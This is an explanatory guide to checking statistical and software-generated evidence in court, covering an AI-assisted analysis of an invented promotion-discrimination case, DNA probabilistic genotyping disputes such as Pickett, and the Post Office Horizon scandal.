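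A spot check would probably miss this. If the economist picked 30 employees at random and looked up their contracts, the chance of including at least one of the five women would be about 16%. Even if all 30 records were correct, the error rate in the whole file could plausibly be as high as 10%. Checking all 138 recorded promotions wouldn't reveal the five that the file leaves out either. Spot checks are good at finding faults that affect many records, such as a misread date format, but comparing totals is a better way to find missing records.

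In 2003, a Dutch court sentenced Lucia de Berk, a children's nurse, to life imprisonment for murder. An expert had calculated a 1 in 324 million probability that her shifts would coincide by chance with so many deaths and resuscitations. The Royal Statistical Society and Inns of Court College of Advocacy's *Statistics and probability for advocates* (2017), a guide for lawyers in England and Wales, explains that the expert had incorrect data on her shifts, combined the probabilities wrongly and made doubtful assumptions, such as that an incident was equally likely on every shift. Other statisticians later calculated that an innocent nurse had a 1 in 26 chance of experiencing as many incidents, and an appeal court cleared her in 2010. Comparing the data with the hospital's rota could have exposed the incorrect shifts, but not the faulty method or assumptions.

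Tracing the data would not correct the comparison in the promotion case either, because the 150 ineligible people work for the company and so belong in its personnel file.

### Reading the code and recomputing the key figures

Rerunning the assistant's code on the original file, preferably on another computer, shows whether the figures in the report come from that code and that file. It can reveal a figure that someone typed in by hand or a table left over from an earlier version. It will not reveal an error in the code itself, such as counting ineligible staff, because the rerun will repeat the error.

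Reading the code can reveal that mistake. A reader who knows the programming language should focus on the lines that drop, merge or group records, since those determine who is in the comparison. Here the reader would look for a line that uses the date each person joined and find none. Such omissions may be hard to notice in an agent's program that runs to hundreds of lines, so it is best to read the code alongside the written plan.

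The economist should also recompute the most important figures without using the assistant's code or its summary table. For two promotion rates, this takes a spreadsheet and one formula:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the promotion rates for men and women, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women, and p is the rate for everyone together. The denominator is the standard error, so z is the gap between the two rates measured in standard errors. The company promoted 138 of 900 people, or 15.3%, which gives a standard error of about 2.42 percentage points. Dividing the six-point gap by 2.42 gives a z of about 2.48, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.013 in a table of the normal distribution. For eligible staff, z is about 1.39.

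Another program might report 0.017 for the original comparison, because some statistical software applies a small adjustment called a continuity correction unless the user turns it off. Neither figure is a mistake, but the economist should know why they differ before the company's lawyer asks.

Recomputing catches errors in the arithmetic, the formula or the copying. It is most useful when a colleague does it from the source data without seeing the original answer. But if the economist tells the colleague to compare "all staff", the colleague will get the same 18% and 12%.

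### Testing the tool on a known answer

The economist can also give the assistant a problem with a known answer. A practice file might contain 40 invented employees, including a duplicate, someone with no recorded sex, several people with too little service and a few dates that Americans and Europeans would read differently. The economist works out the correct promotion rates by hand and compares them with the assistant's.

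Another test uses the real file but randomly reassigns the labels "man" and "woman" among the employees, which removes any real connection between sex and promotion. If the economist repeats this 1,000 times, running the same code each time, about 50 of the results should be significant at the 5% level. If 200 are significant, the method produces too many false positives. This test can catch the error of counting one employee's twelve monthly rows as twelve people, as long as all of an employee's rows get the same label.

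Both tests have to use the code that produced the report. A chat assistant may write a new program for each request, so success on the practice file means little if the economist then asks it to start again with the real file. An expert who cannot read the code of a closed forensic program has to rely much more on testing it on known cases.

Language models that label documents need this kind of test even more. Thomas and colleagues gave 20 models 100 reviews of scientific papers from 2020 and asked which ones an AI had written. Capable chatbots were not yet publicly available, so the correct answer was none. With the simplest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when it received them one at a time, but 13 when it received them in batches of ten. A legal team with thousands of documents would probably use batches to save money, and without a known answer it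 would have no reason to suspect the result.

A practice file cannot contain every problem in the real file. It also cannot show whether the economist is asking the right question, so the assistant could pass every test and still compare the wrong groups.

### Why arithmetic cannot settle the promotion case

A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation with other defensible choices to see whether the conclusion still holds. In the promotion case, the obvious alternatives are to leave out ineligible staff and to compare men and women within each of the company's two departments.

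| Comparison | Men promoted | Women promoted | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 90 of 500 (18%) | 48 of 400 (12%) | 6 points | 0.013 |
| Eligible staff | 90 of 450 (20%) | 48 of 300 (16%) | 4 points | 0.17 |
| Eligible staff in department A | 72 of 300 (24%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | None | 1.0 |
| Eligible staff in department B | 18 of 150 (12%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | None | 1.0 |

The gap disappears, as in the earlier university admissions example, because department A promotes people at twice the rate of department B and has two-thirds of the eligible men but only one-third of the eligible women. Every figure in the table is correct, so rechecking the calculations won't show which comparison the court should use. That depends on what the women allege and how people came to be in each department.

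Comparing people within a department is reasonable if staff chose their departments or the company placed them according to relevant qualifications. These figures do not support a claim by a woman in department B that her managers favoured the men she worked with.

But if managers steered women away from department A, the assignment to departments is part of the discrimination, and adjusting for department hides that part. If the 300 eligible women had been divided between the departments in the same proportions as the men, and promotion rates within each department had stayed the same, 60 of the women would have been promoted instead of 48. An analysis that compares people only within departments misses those 12 lost promotions.

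Two-thirds of eligible men are in department A, compared with one-third of eligible women. The difference has a z-score of about 9, so chance is not a believable explanation. These figures don't show whether the cause was steering or a difference in who applied. The court needs job applications, qualifications, managers' emails and witnesses to determine that.

Even the eligibility rule may be open to dispute. A quarter of the women had less than two years' service, compared with a tenth of the men. If the company used to refuse to hire women, the rule carries forward some of that discrimination. Leaving out people the company could not have promoted is still right if the women allege unfair decisions among candidates, but not if they are challenging the rule itself.

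American courts have dealt with similar choices. In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York* (1989), a federal appeals court described how claimants use regression to isolate the influence of sex on decisions such as pay. Claimants first have to specify the "legitimate" (nondiscriminatory) factors that could explain a difference. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, quotes the opinion in a guide for judges. In the promotion case, the two sides would dispute whether department is a legitimate factor.

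The Expert Witness Profiler's *Economics Expert Allowed to Testify Despite Not Considering Job Tenure* describes a US case in which an economist, David M. Lang, left length of service out of a regression because discrimination had affected it. The court refused to exclude his opinions. It treated the choice of variables as a matter of professional judgement when discrimination may have tainted some of them, and said that leaving one out generally affects the weight of the evidence, not its admissibility. An expert who makes such a choice may therefore have to defend it to a jury.

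The company's expert also has to avoid overclaiming, because the data are consistent with equal treatment within departments but don't prove it. For eligible staff, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.6 points in women's favour to 9.6 points in men's, which includes both zero and the original six-point gap. In department A, where only 100 women were eligible, the interval around the observed gap of zero extends nearly ten points either way.

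Thomas and colleagues point out that choosing which sensitivity analyses to run and report is another opportunity for p-hacking. Since competent analysts, human or AI, can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, a few results that agree may only reflect the expert's selection. The economist should list the sensitivity analyses in the plan and report them all. The advocates' guide, from the Royal Statistical Society and Inns of Court College of Advocacy, likewise says that an expert must summarise any range of opinion and explain the conclusion reached.

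### Matching each sentence to a figure

Once the numbers are settled, the economist can write beside each sentence of the text the table cell or document that supports it. In *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*, Dyer, Karim and Park (2025) advise lawyers to treat every AI-assisted sentence as unverified and to check every calculation, quotation and exhibit reference.

After the economist removes ineligible staff, three claims in the assistant's original paragraph fail this check. The "50% more likely" figure came from dividing 18% by 12%, but the new rates give 25%. The difference is no longer statistically significant. The table also doesn't support the claim that the company's process disadvantages women, because it contains only promotion rates, not their causes. Leftover claims like these are easy to overlook when someone updates a table without rewriting the summary.

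A supportable version would be that the company promoted 20% of eligible men and 16% of eligible women, and that a gap at least this large would arise about 17% of the time if promotion were unrelated to sex. It would also include the facts that the company promoted eligible men and women at equal rates within each department, and that the analysis does not cover how the company assigned people to departments.

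This check finds unsupported sentences but not omissions. A draft that gives the 20% and 16% figures but never mentions departments would pass. The economist should therefore also take each analysis in the plan and the assistant's log and find where the report discusses it.

### Saving a record of the work

A *provenance record* contains everything another person would need to reconstruct the analysis. In the promotion case, it would include the original personnel file, the cleaned version, the code, the outputs, the names and versions of the assistant and other software, and every prompt and reply, including those not used in the final analysis. A note of who checked what, and when, is also useful. For each data file, the economist can add a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file.

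Dyer and colleagues describe *In re Weber*, a New York trust dispute decided in 2024, in which an expert used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check a damages calculation. The expert could not remember what he had typed, say what sources Copilot had relied on or explain how it produced its answers. When the court repeated a single prompt in Copilot, it got a different value each time. An expert therefore needs to save the reply and the code as well as the prompt, because the prompt alone may not be enough to recreate the answer.

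A complete record of an analysis lets other people, including the company's expert, find mistakes in it, but it does not make the analysis sound. It is best to start the record before the first prompt, because no one can reliably reconstruct a long chat session from memory. That is also the time to check whether the tool is secure enough for confidential personnel data.

### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

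An ordinary plan gives less protection when a language model supplies the data. Suppose the economist wants to know whether managers praised men more than women, and has a model label the written appraisals of all 750 eligible staff as favourable or unfavourable. The economist could try twenty prompts, find one that shows a large difference, and then write a plan specifying that prompt.

In June 2026, Thomas and colleagues proposed a way to prevent researchers from tuning a prompt to the model used in the final analysis. The researcher refines the prompt and settings on current models, then publicly registers them with the planned analysis and exact rules for which future models qualify. The final analysis uses the first qualifying model released after registration. Since that model did not exist when the researcher registered the plan, nobody could have tuned the prompt to it.

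They tested the idea with the old paper reviews and with food diaries. For the diaries, the models had to choose which of two consecutive days was lower in calories, and the second day was lower about half the time. They tried 11 configurations, which varied the wording of the prompt, the model's settings and the number of items in a batch. They counted a configuration as successful p-hacking if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs.

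For the reviews, 23 combinations of model and configuration gave a misleading result. In 17 of those cases, the same configuration did not give a misleading result with the next model. For the diaries, the figure was 32 of 44. Thomas and colleagues then followed their own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Seven configurations had given misleading results with the previous model, but only one of them did so with Grok 4.20.

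In the diary tests, a configuration that had misled one model misled the next 27% of the time, compared with 24% for all the valid tests. Picking a misleading configuration therefore gave a researcher almost no advantage once the model changed, which is what the protocol is designed to ensure. But the small difference also suggests that many of the "hacks" were luck, so the diary result is less impressive than it looks. With 100 diary pairs, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about three times in ten.

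The median wait for a new model was about ten days, which would suit most litigation. The protocol also seems to preserve real findings. When the researchers built differences into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as the same model did on a second attempt. Even if a dishonest researcher registered the configuration most likely to mislead, the protocol stopped at least 60% of the hacks.

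An expert could still register several plans privately and reveal only the successful one, or drop the analysis if the new model produced an unwelcome result. Sending the plan to the opponent when registering it would make both harder. The experiments covered two simple labelling tasks. A newer model also isn't necessarily accurate, so people would still need to label a sample of the appraisals. The protocol doesn't help with the main promotion figures, where the disputed choices are about eligibility and departments.

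### Using a second AI model as reviewer

Another AI model can review the assistant's work quickly and cheaply, and it will find some mistakes. It will find fewer if the two models tend to make the same ones. Suppose a report contains six errors, and the second model catches 80% of the errors it would not have made itself and none of those it would have. If it would have made none of the six, about one remains on average. If it would have made three of them, between three and four remain on average.

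Models share errors, as the earlier study of software repairs found, and the experiment by Thomas and colleagues offers some indirect evidence of this. When a configuration led one model to label human reviews as AI-written, it also misled the next model, usually from a different company, 26% of the time, compared with 12% across all valid review tests. The numbers are small, and the diary task showed almost no such pattern. A second opinion from another company's model is therefore probably helpful but not fully independent.

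In the promotion case, a second model given the same file and question would probably also report 18% and 12%, because the file doesn't include the eligibility rule. This agreement would confirm the arithmetic but wouldn't test whether the right staff were counted.

The second model is more useful if it receives the promotion policy, the women's allegations and the raw data, but not the first model's answer. The economist can ask it to calculate the rates, list every group it excluded and name the choices most likely to change the result. It might well suggest a comparison by department. The economist has to investigate each suggestion, partly because a model told to find fault may criticise sound work. Even if the second model finds nothing, the economist still has to do the other checks.

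### What the statistical profession expects

A court or an opposing expert can measure this work against professional codes, although these are not rules of evidence. The American Statistical Association applies its guidelines to anyone who summarises, analyses or presents data, whatever their job title. That covers the economist and, read literally, a trainee lawyer who makes a bar chart with an AI assistant.

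Under those guidelines, practitioners accept full responsibility for their work, explain how they processed the data and handled missing values, and resist pressure to interpret results selectively. They deliver only work they would be willing to have peer reviewed. The guidelines also include a reminder to organisations that a valid study may not produce the result its sponsor wants. An economist who saw the figures for eligible staff but reported only the p-value of 0.013 would struggle to reconcile that with the guidelines.

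In its statement on AI, the American Statistical Association (2024) says that practitioners "should not rely blindly on AI and become lax in their statistical practice". They should be able to audit and justify the systems they use, and should set points at which someone reviews the quality of the work. One sensible review would be to check the eligibility of the 900 staff before the assistant calculates anything.

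In Britain, the Royal Statistical Society's *Code of Conduct* (2025) requires fellows to take personal responsibility for work that bears their name and for the work of colleagues they supervise. When they use AI for statistics, they should validate the results, communicate them transparently, and ensure that the model's training data are appropriate and representative. The last requirement makes sense for a model the statistician has built, but someone using a commercial chat assistant can rarely inspect its training data and can only validate its results.

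### Questions for the witness box

Before signing the report, the expert should be able to answer these questions aloud, with the computer closed:

- What exactly does this figure measure, and why is that the right question for this claim?
- Who is in the comparison, who is not, and who made that decision?
- Where did the data come from, and what did you compare them with?
- How do you get from the two promotion rates to the p-value, and what does the p-value mean?
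- Which choices did you make, and which did the software make?
- What other analyses did you or the software run, and what did they show?
- Why did you adjust for department, or why not, and what evidence would change your mind?
- What did you check yourself, and what did you find?
- What can't this analysis tell the court?

Repeating the assistant's explanation is a poor way to answer questions about the analysis. When asked about the p-value, the economist should be able to explain the 17% without calling it the probability that the company is innocent. When asked about departments, the economist might say that the gap disappears within each department, that this matters only if the company assigned employees to departments fairly, and that the personnel file cannot show whether it did.

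An expert who understands how software works may still be unable to justify how it was used. Dyer and colleagues describe *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a 2025 patent case in a US federal court in Delaware, in which a damages expert used two commercial tools to score patents. He could not explain how one tool calculated its scores. He understood the other tool's calculation but had given every factor equal weight without a reason that connected those factors to a patent's value. The court found both uses unreliable and excluded the testimony. An economist who can recite the formula for z but can't justify comparing all 900 staff has a similar problem.

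These questions might never come up at trial. The Law Commission for England and Wales, quoted in the advocates' guide, found that cross-examining lawyers tend to attack an expert's credibility instead of testing the basis of the opinion. The instructing lawyer should therefore ask the expert these questions before serving the report.

### Checks for a lawyer without statistical training

A lawyer can do much of this work. Comparing the plan with the pleadings and the promotion policy requires legal skill rather than statistics. Anyone can ask whether the company could have promoted all 900 people, and in this case the answer changes the result. The lawyer also has to tell the economist whether the women are challenging how the company assigned people to departments, because the economist cannot learn that from the data.

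The lawyer can recompute the percentages with a calculator and confirm that the departments add up to the totals. The two departments promoted 72 and 18 men, for a total of 90, and had 300 and 150 eligible men, for a total of 450. The lawyer can also compare the headcount and the number of promotions with payroll records and look up some employees in the original files. Finally, the lawyer can match each sentence to a figure and make sure that the prompts and replies are in the record.

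Reading the code, choosing the statistical test and deciding whether the data satisfy its assumptions all require training. The guide from the Royal Statistical Society and Inns of Court College of Advocacy says that most advocates need help with statistical evidence and should ask for it frankly, starting with their own expert. If the case depends on the promotion figures, the lawyer should also have a second statistician check the economist's work. The guide suggests that a court may expect a statistical expert witness to be a Chartered Statistician, a title awarded by the Royal Statistical Society.

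## Forensic programs whose workings are closed or hard to explain

The economist in the promotion case could read the assistant's code and recompute its main figures with one formula. People who use or challenge some forensic programs can't do either, because the developer keeps the code secret and the calculation is far too long to repeat by hand. Much of the litigation concerns *probabilistic genotyping*, software that assesses whether a particular person contributed to a mixed DNA sample.

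### How the software weighs a mixed sample

A laboratory copies DNA from a set of fixed locations and measures the length of each fragment. A person has at most two length variants, called alleles, at each location, one inherited from each parent. When a stain comes from one person, an analyst can simply compare its alleles with a suspect's.

A swab from a gun may hold DNA from an unknown number of people whose alleles overlap. The process that copies the DNA adds small false signals, called stutter, next to the real ones. If there is very little DNA, a real allele may fail to appear (drop-out) or a stray fragment may add one (drop-in). Such samples leave much more room for interpretation, as the Superior Court of New Jersey explained in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a murder case about access to software that interprets them.

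The program tries out many combinations of alleles that could have produced the signals and gives more weight to those that fit better. It reports a *likelihood ratio*:

P(evidence if the person contributed) / P(evidence if they did not)

A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the person contributed, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

Suppose one person left a faint trace that shows only allele 12 at one location. The suspect has alleles 12 and 14, so if the suspect left the trace, the 14 must have dropped out. If each allele has a 20% chance of dropping out, the probability of seeing only the 12 is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%.

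If someone else left it, the probability of the evidence depends on how common allele 12 is. If its frequency is 10%, 1% of people have two copies, and we can assume that they always show a 12 alone. Another 18% have one copy and show a 12 alone 16% of the time. The probability of the evidence is therefore about 3.9%, and the likelihood ratio is 16 divided by 3.9, or about 4. If the chance of drop-out were 1% instead of 20%, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.8, which slightly favours the suspect.

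In simple cases the program multiplies the ratios from all the locations. An assumption that doubles the ratio at each of 20 locations therefore raises the final figure about a millionfold.

### Why the ratio is not the probability of guilt

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if the suspect did not. It does not mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the suspect contributed. Those odds also depend on the other evidence:

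odds after the DNA evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The table applies this to a ratio of 1,000, assuming that exactly one person left the DNA and that, before the test, everyone in the group was equally likely to have done so.

| Other people who could have left the DNA | Odds before the test | Probability that the suspect left it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 10 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 50% |
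| 10,000 | 1 to 10,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Even judges make this mistake. In *Pickett*, the Superior Court of New Jersey described the ratio as comparing the probability that a given person contributed with the probability that an unrelated person did. The last column covers that comparison, which the software cannot calculate from the DNA alone. *When algorithms testify*, a 2026 review of AI in DNA analysis, correctly describes the ratio as comparing two probabilities of observing the DNA profile.

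A person can also contribute DNA without committing the crime, for example by handling a gun a week before someone else fires it. The ratio also depends on who the alternative contributor is assumed to be. Programs normally assume an unrelated person, but a brother shares many of the suspect's alleles, so comparing the suspect with a brother would usually give a much lower ratio.

### What an examiner can test without the code

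An opposing expert can start with the inputs. People must choose the number of contributors, the population whose allele frequencies to use, and the *analytical threshold*, which is the minimum height a peak in the data must reach to count as DNA instead of background noise. The expert can run a sensitivity analysis, varying these values to see how much the result changes. It also matters whether the analyst settled them before seeing the suspect's profile, since a faint peak is easier to dismiss as noise when it doesn't fit that profile.

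Some programs reduce the number of such decisions. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* (2026), a review of methods for separating mixed samples, notes that version 2.6 of STRmix, one of the most widely used programs, lets the analyst allow for two consecutive numbers of contributors, such as three and four, instead of picking one.

Repeating the run with identical settings tests how stable the random sampling is. STRmix samples the possible combinations at random, because there are too many to check one by one, so its answer varies a little from run to run. If five runs give ratios ranging from 200 to 40 million, nobody should rely on any of them. If all five give a ratio near a million, that suggests the sampling has settled. But the ratio may still be wrong, because a program that assumes the wrong number of contributors can give almost the same wrong answer every time.

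To check a program's answers, someone has to run it on samples whose contributors are known. Adamowicz, Rambo and Clarke (2022) describe such a *validation study* at the University of Nebraska in *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software*. They created more than 280 mixtures with two to five contributors in various proportions and ran over 2,600 analyses on them. A much larger study of STRmix pooled 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories and, according to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, found consistent performance across different testing kits, instruments and mixture ratios.

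A simple mathematical check can help test whether a program's likelihood ratios are too high. If the program's model is correct, the average ratio for people who did not contribute to a mixture is exactly 1, so no more than one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. A tester who compares a mixture with 100,000 people known not to have contributed should find at most about 100 such ratios, and 400 would be strong evidence that the program overstates the strength of the evidence. A ratio of a billion is much harder to test this way. The studies listed in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* include large tests of STRmix on non-contributors. Some use importance sampling, a technique for estimating how often rare results occur without running billions of comparisons.

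Studies of real casework provide weaker evidence because nobody knows for certain who contributed to a real crime sample. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014) compared the program TrueAllele with two manual methods on 92 mixtures from 72 criminal cases, and measured how much more information the program extracted. The lead author, Mark Perlin, co-founded Cybergenetics, the company that makes TrueAllele.

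The size of a validation study can be misleading too. Suppose the disputed sample has four contributors and the suspect allegedly contributed 3% of it. A court can learn little about that sample from a study of 2,825 mixtures if only ten of them were similar. The revised note to proposed Rule 707 lists factors for judging validation.

### What the scientific reviews concluded

In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed several forensic methods. It considered probabilistic genotyping a clear improvement on subjective interpretation of complex DNA mixtures. But it thought the published studies established the method's validity only for mixtures of up to three people in which the person of interest contributed at least 20% of the DNA. The council also wanted independent scientists to examine whether the methods were valid and whether the software carried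 them out correctly.

The 31-laboratory study was a response to that report and included mixtures outside the council's range. STRmix's developers helped write the study, so it did not settle the question of independence.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, then did its own review. In a 2021 draft, NIST said that outsiders did not have enough public data to assess how reliable DNA mixture interpretation was, including by these programs. Laboratories had done many validation tests but often published only summaries, so nobody else could pick out the test mixtures that resembled a particular case. NIST published the final review in 2024.

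### When two programs disagree

Comparing programs can expose assumptions that repeated runs of one program would not. Different programs often agree well. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* reports that STRmix and EuroForMix, a program whose code anyone can inspect, gave likelihood ratios that matched to four significant figures for DNA from one person. For mixtures, the two programs' ratios were generally within a factor of ten of each other.

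They can also differ by much more. In *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, William Thompson (2023) examined a federal criminal case in which STRmix and TrueAllele had analysed the same item. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023) explain in *Commentary on* Thompson's article that the case was in California, where a man accused of drug possession had asked for DNA tests on two packages of drugs. Both programs' results supported the conclusion that he had not contributed DNA to the item. STRmix calculated a likelihood ratio of 24 in his favour, while TrueAllele calculated one between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

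Both programs' results therefore favored the conclusion that the man had not touched the package, but they differed in strength by a factor of at least 50,000. That difference could matter a great deal to a jury. If the other evidence had made the odds 24 to 1 that he touched the package, STRmix's result would reduce them to even, while TrueAllele's lowest figure would make them 50,000 to 1 against.

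Thompson examined the results location by location and traced the gap to small differences in modelling, thresholds and the estimated proportions of the mixture. TrueAllele had also used an ad hoc procedure to assign ratios at some locations. No single difference had to be large, since a factor of 1.72 at each of 20 locations multiplies to about 50,000. Thompson concluded that the results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions" and called for validation on samples that closely resemble the evidence.

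The developers of both programs rejected this criticism. Cybergenetics called Thompson's report "completely wrong" and said that both programs were right, given their different methods and data. In *Comments arising from WJ Thompson* (2023), Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, a group that includes one of STRmix's developers, similarly argued that the two programs had received different inputs and that making the inputs more alike made the results more alike.

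This is a good defence of the programs, but it doesn't help a court much. Both laboratories started with the same physical item, so the difference in inputs came from how people and software processed it. A judge who hears only one figure would not know that another accepted approach gives a figure 50,000 times larger. Cybergenetics also reports that changing the peak thresholds made STRmix's ratios vary by a factor of a trillion. Cybergenetics is a competitor of STRmix, and no laboratory may ever choose some of those thresholds. Still, the result is a strong reason to ask for the ratio at several reasonable thresholds.

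### The dispute over source code

Outside testing checks a program without examining its internal workings. Defence lawyers have also asked to inspect those workings, most prominently in *Pickett*. In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara within a few blocks and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route Pickett had taken. Ordinary DNA analysis showed that Pickett was the main contributor to two samples from the mask, but the swabs from the guns did not meet the criteria for that method. Prosecutors sent the remaining data to Cybergenetics, whose program, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to the revolver.

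No New Jersey court had yet ruled on TrueAllele. The trial judge held a hearing under the *Frye* test, which requires that the relevant scientific community generally accept a method, and Perlin testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for TrueAllele's source code (the instructions programmers write) and records of how the company had developed the program.

The defence argued that code can carry out a sound published method incorrectly. Its best example was FST, a program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge granted access to FST's code, the defence expert Nathaniel Adams found that the code did not implement the method used in the program's validation studies. Upturn, a group that studies technology and justice, added that the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's evidence was newer than every validation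 study the prosecution had cited.

Perlin replied that the code was a trade secret and immaterial to the case. At least ten other groups had developed similar software, and a competitor could profit from the code. The company had published its method, let people test the program online, and could cite more than 30 validation studies and publications. Perlin also said that reading the code would be impractical because it had about 170,000 lines, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

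Cybergenetics offered to let the defence expert inspect the code, but only under supervision and video recording. The expert could take handwritten notes but could not run the code, and would automatically owe $1 million for a breach. Adams said nobody could do a rigorous review on those terms. The defence proposed a court order that would keep the code confidential and bar experts with a stake in competing software. The order would also let the defence expert use software tools and copy relevant lines into a report.

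The appeal court sided with the defence in February 2021. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need is entitled to the code, under a protective order, along with design documents, test records, bug reports and change logs. Judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis (including support from an expert), how specific it is, and how to protect the company's secrets. The court noted that Perlin had not mentioned that he and Cybergenetics employees had taken part in the validation studies. New Jersey's Attorney General had argued that the *Frye* test does not require a program to be infallible, but conceded that disclosure would not prejudice the prosecution.

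The court was right that validation can miss faults in code. If a fault affects one mixture in 1,000, a study of 280 mixtures has about a 76% chance of never encountering it. A code reviewer who knows where to look might find it in an afternoon. Perlin's estimate of eight and a half years for reading the code assumes that someone reads every line at the same speed, whereas reviewers normally concentrate on the parts that matter and run the code with test data. But code review can't replace validation either, because it gives no error rate and won't reveal that an analyst entered three contributors when there were four.

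The evidence about past code reviews was less one-sided than the court's opinion suggests. The court wrote that analysts had found errors in STRmix after its makers had to reveal the code in 2015. Thirteen days after the decision, STRmix (2021) stated that some of the claims about its program in the briefs were incorrect. On the same day, county prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing in part that it had relied on incorrect information, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021).

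Other courts have not required disclosure of the code. In 2022 New York's highest court upheld a conviction in *People v. Wakefield* even though the defence had not seen TrueAllele's code, finding that scientists generally accepted the program. In a later New Jersey murder case, *State v. Caneiro*, prosecutors defended STRmix by citing how much it had been tested on known samples. They also said in their brief that most of the defence experts who criticised the program had never tried it. Whether a defendant gets the code therefore depends heavily on the state, the program and how specifically the defence can explain what it wants to look for.

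### When the person who ran the program does not testify

A defendant may be unable to question the analyst either. The US Constitution's Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. This right covers *testimonial* statements, roughly those made mainly to create evidence for a prosecution. If the prosecution uses such a statement to prove that its contents are true, the person who made it must normally appear for cross-examination.

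In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), an analyst had tested suspected drugs but had left the laboratory before the trial. Another analyst testified using the first one's notes and report, and presented the conclusions as an independent opinion. Arizona's courts allowed this, reasoning that the notes only explained the basis of that opinion. The US Supreme Court disagreed because the notes supported the opinion only if they were true, so the prosecution was using them for their truth. The Court left it to the state courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial.

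*Smith* did not involve probabilistic genotyping, but the same situation could easily arise with it. Suppose one analyst processes a swab, decides that it contains DNA from three people, dismisses one peak as stutter and runs the program. The analyst then moves away, and a supervisor tells the jury that the likelihood ratio is one million. That figure helps the prosecution only if the first analyst used the right swab and described the work accurately. After *Smith*, the prosecution can't avoid the problem by calling the figure the supervisor's own opinion.

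The supervisor could rerun the program from the raw data and remake every decision about peaks and contributors. The defence could then cross-examine the supervisor about those choices. This would not replace testimony about how the first analyst handled the swab, although the prosecution might argue that routine laboratory notes are not testimonial. Courts will probably disagree about which notes are.

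*Smith* does not give defendants a right to question the software. Many American courts hold that the confrontation right does not cover figures a machine generates by itself, because no person made a statement. An earlier appeal ruling in *Wakefield*, described in the Superior Court of New Jersey's opinion, treated TrueAllele's result as testimonial but held that the statement was Perlin's. Because Perlin had testified, the defendant's confrontation right was not violated. In an ordinary case, the witness is a laboratory analyst who did not design the program and may be unable to answer questions about it, so confrontation reveals the analyst's choices but not the developer's.

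### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In England and Wales, the best-known failure of computer evidence involved Horizon, ordinary accounting software that the Post Office used to record transactions in its branches. When Horizon showed more money than a branch held, the Post Office often accused the branch's sub-postmaster of theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters on Horizon evidence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). There had been 90 convictions in the preceding 11 years.

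A shortfall on the screen is evidence of theft in the same sense that a DNA profile is evidence that someone contributed to a sample. Suppose, using invented figures, that among 10,000 branches, 20 sub-postmasters steal and Horizon shows a shortfall for each of them. Suppose it also shows a false shortfall in 1% of the honest branches. Even with a likelihood ratio of 100, five out of six people under suspicion are innocent, because there are about 100 false shortfalls and only 20 real ones. Any system that covers thousands of honest people can produce this result with a small error rate.

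The law discouraged courts from asking about that error rate. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this rule. After the rule ended, courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant shows the software may have been faulty, the burden of proof moves to whoever relies on it.

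A sub-postmaster could rarely take that first step, because the Post Office and its supplier held the fault records. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues more generally that people without access to a system are unlikely to have the evidence needed to rebut the presumption. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said in a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2024) that the Post Office in effect told defendants it did not have to give them the computer evidence unless they could show what was wrong with it.

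The defence in *Pickett* faced a similar demand, but the prosecution had to establish TrueAllele's reliability before using it, and the defence had an expert who could say which records were needed. In England, more than 500 sub-postmasters had to bring a civil action before Horizon's internal error records were disclosed. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in the system had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. Parliament quashed the remaining Horizon convictions by statute in May 2024.

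### The present state of reform

The presumption is still in force after the scandal. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether it was still suitable, and proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, including evidence from AI. The reform would not cover photographs, text messages, phone extraction reports or breathalyser readouts. Excluding breathalyser readouts is hard to justify, since a breathalyser calculates its result with software. In *Pickett*, the Superior Court of New Jersey noted that after the state's Supreme Court ordered a breathalyser manufacturer to disclose its code, independent reviewers found significant errors in it.

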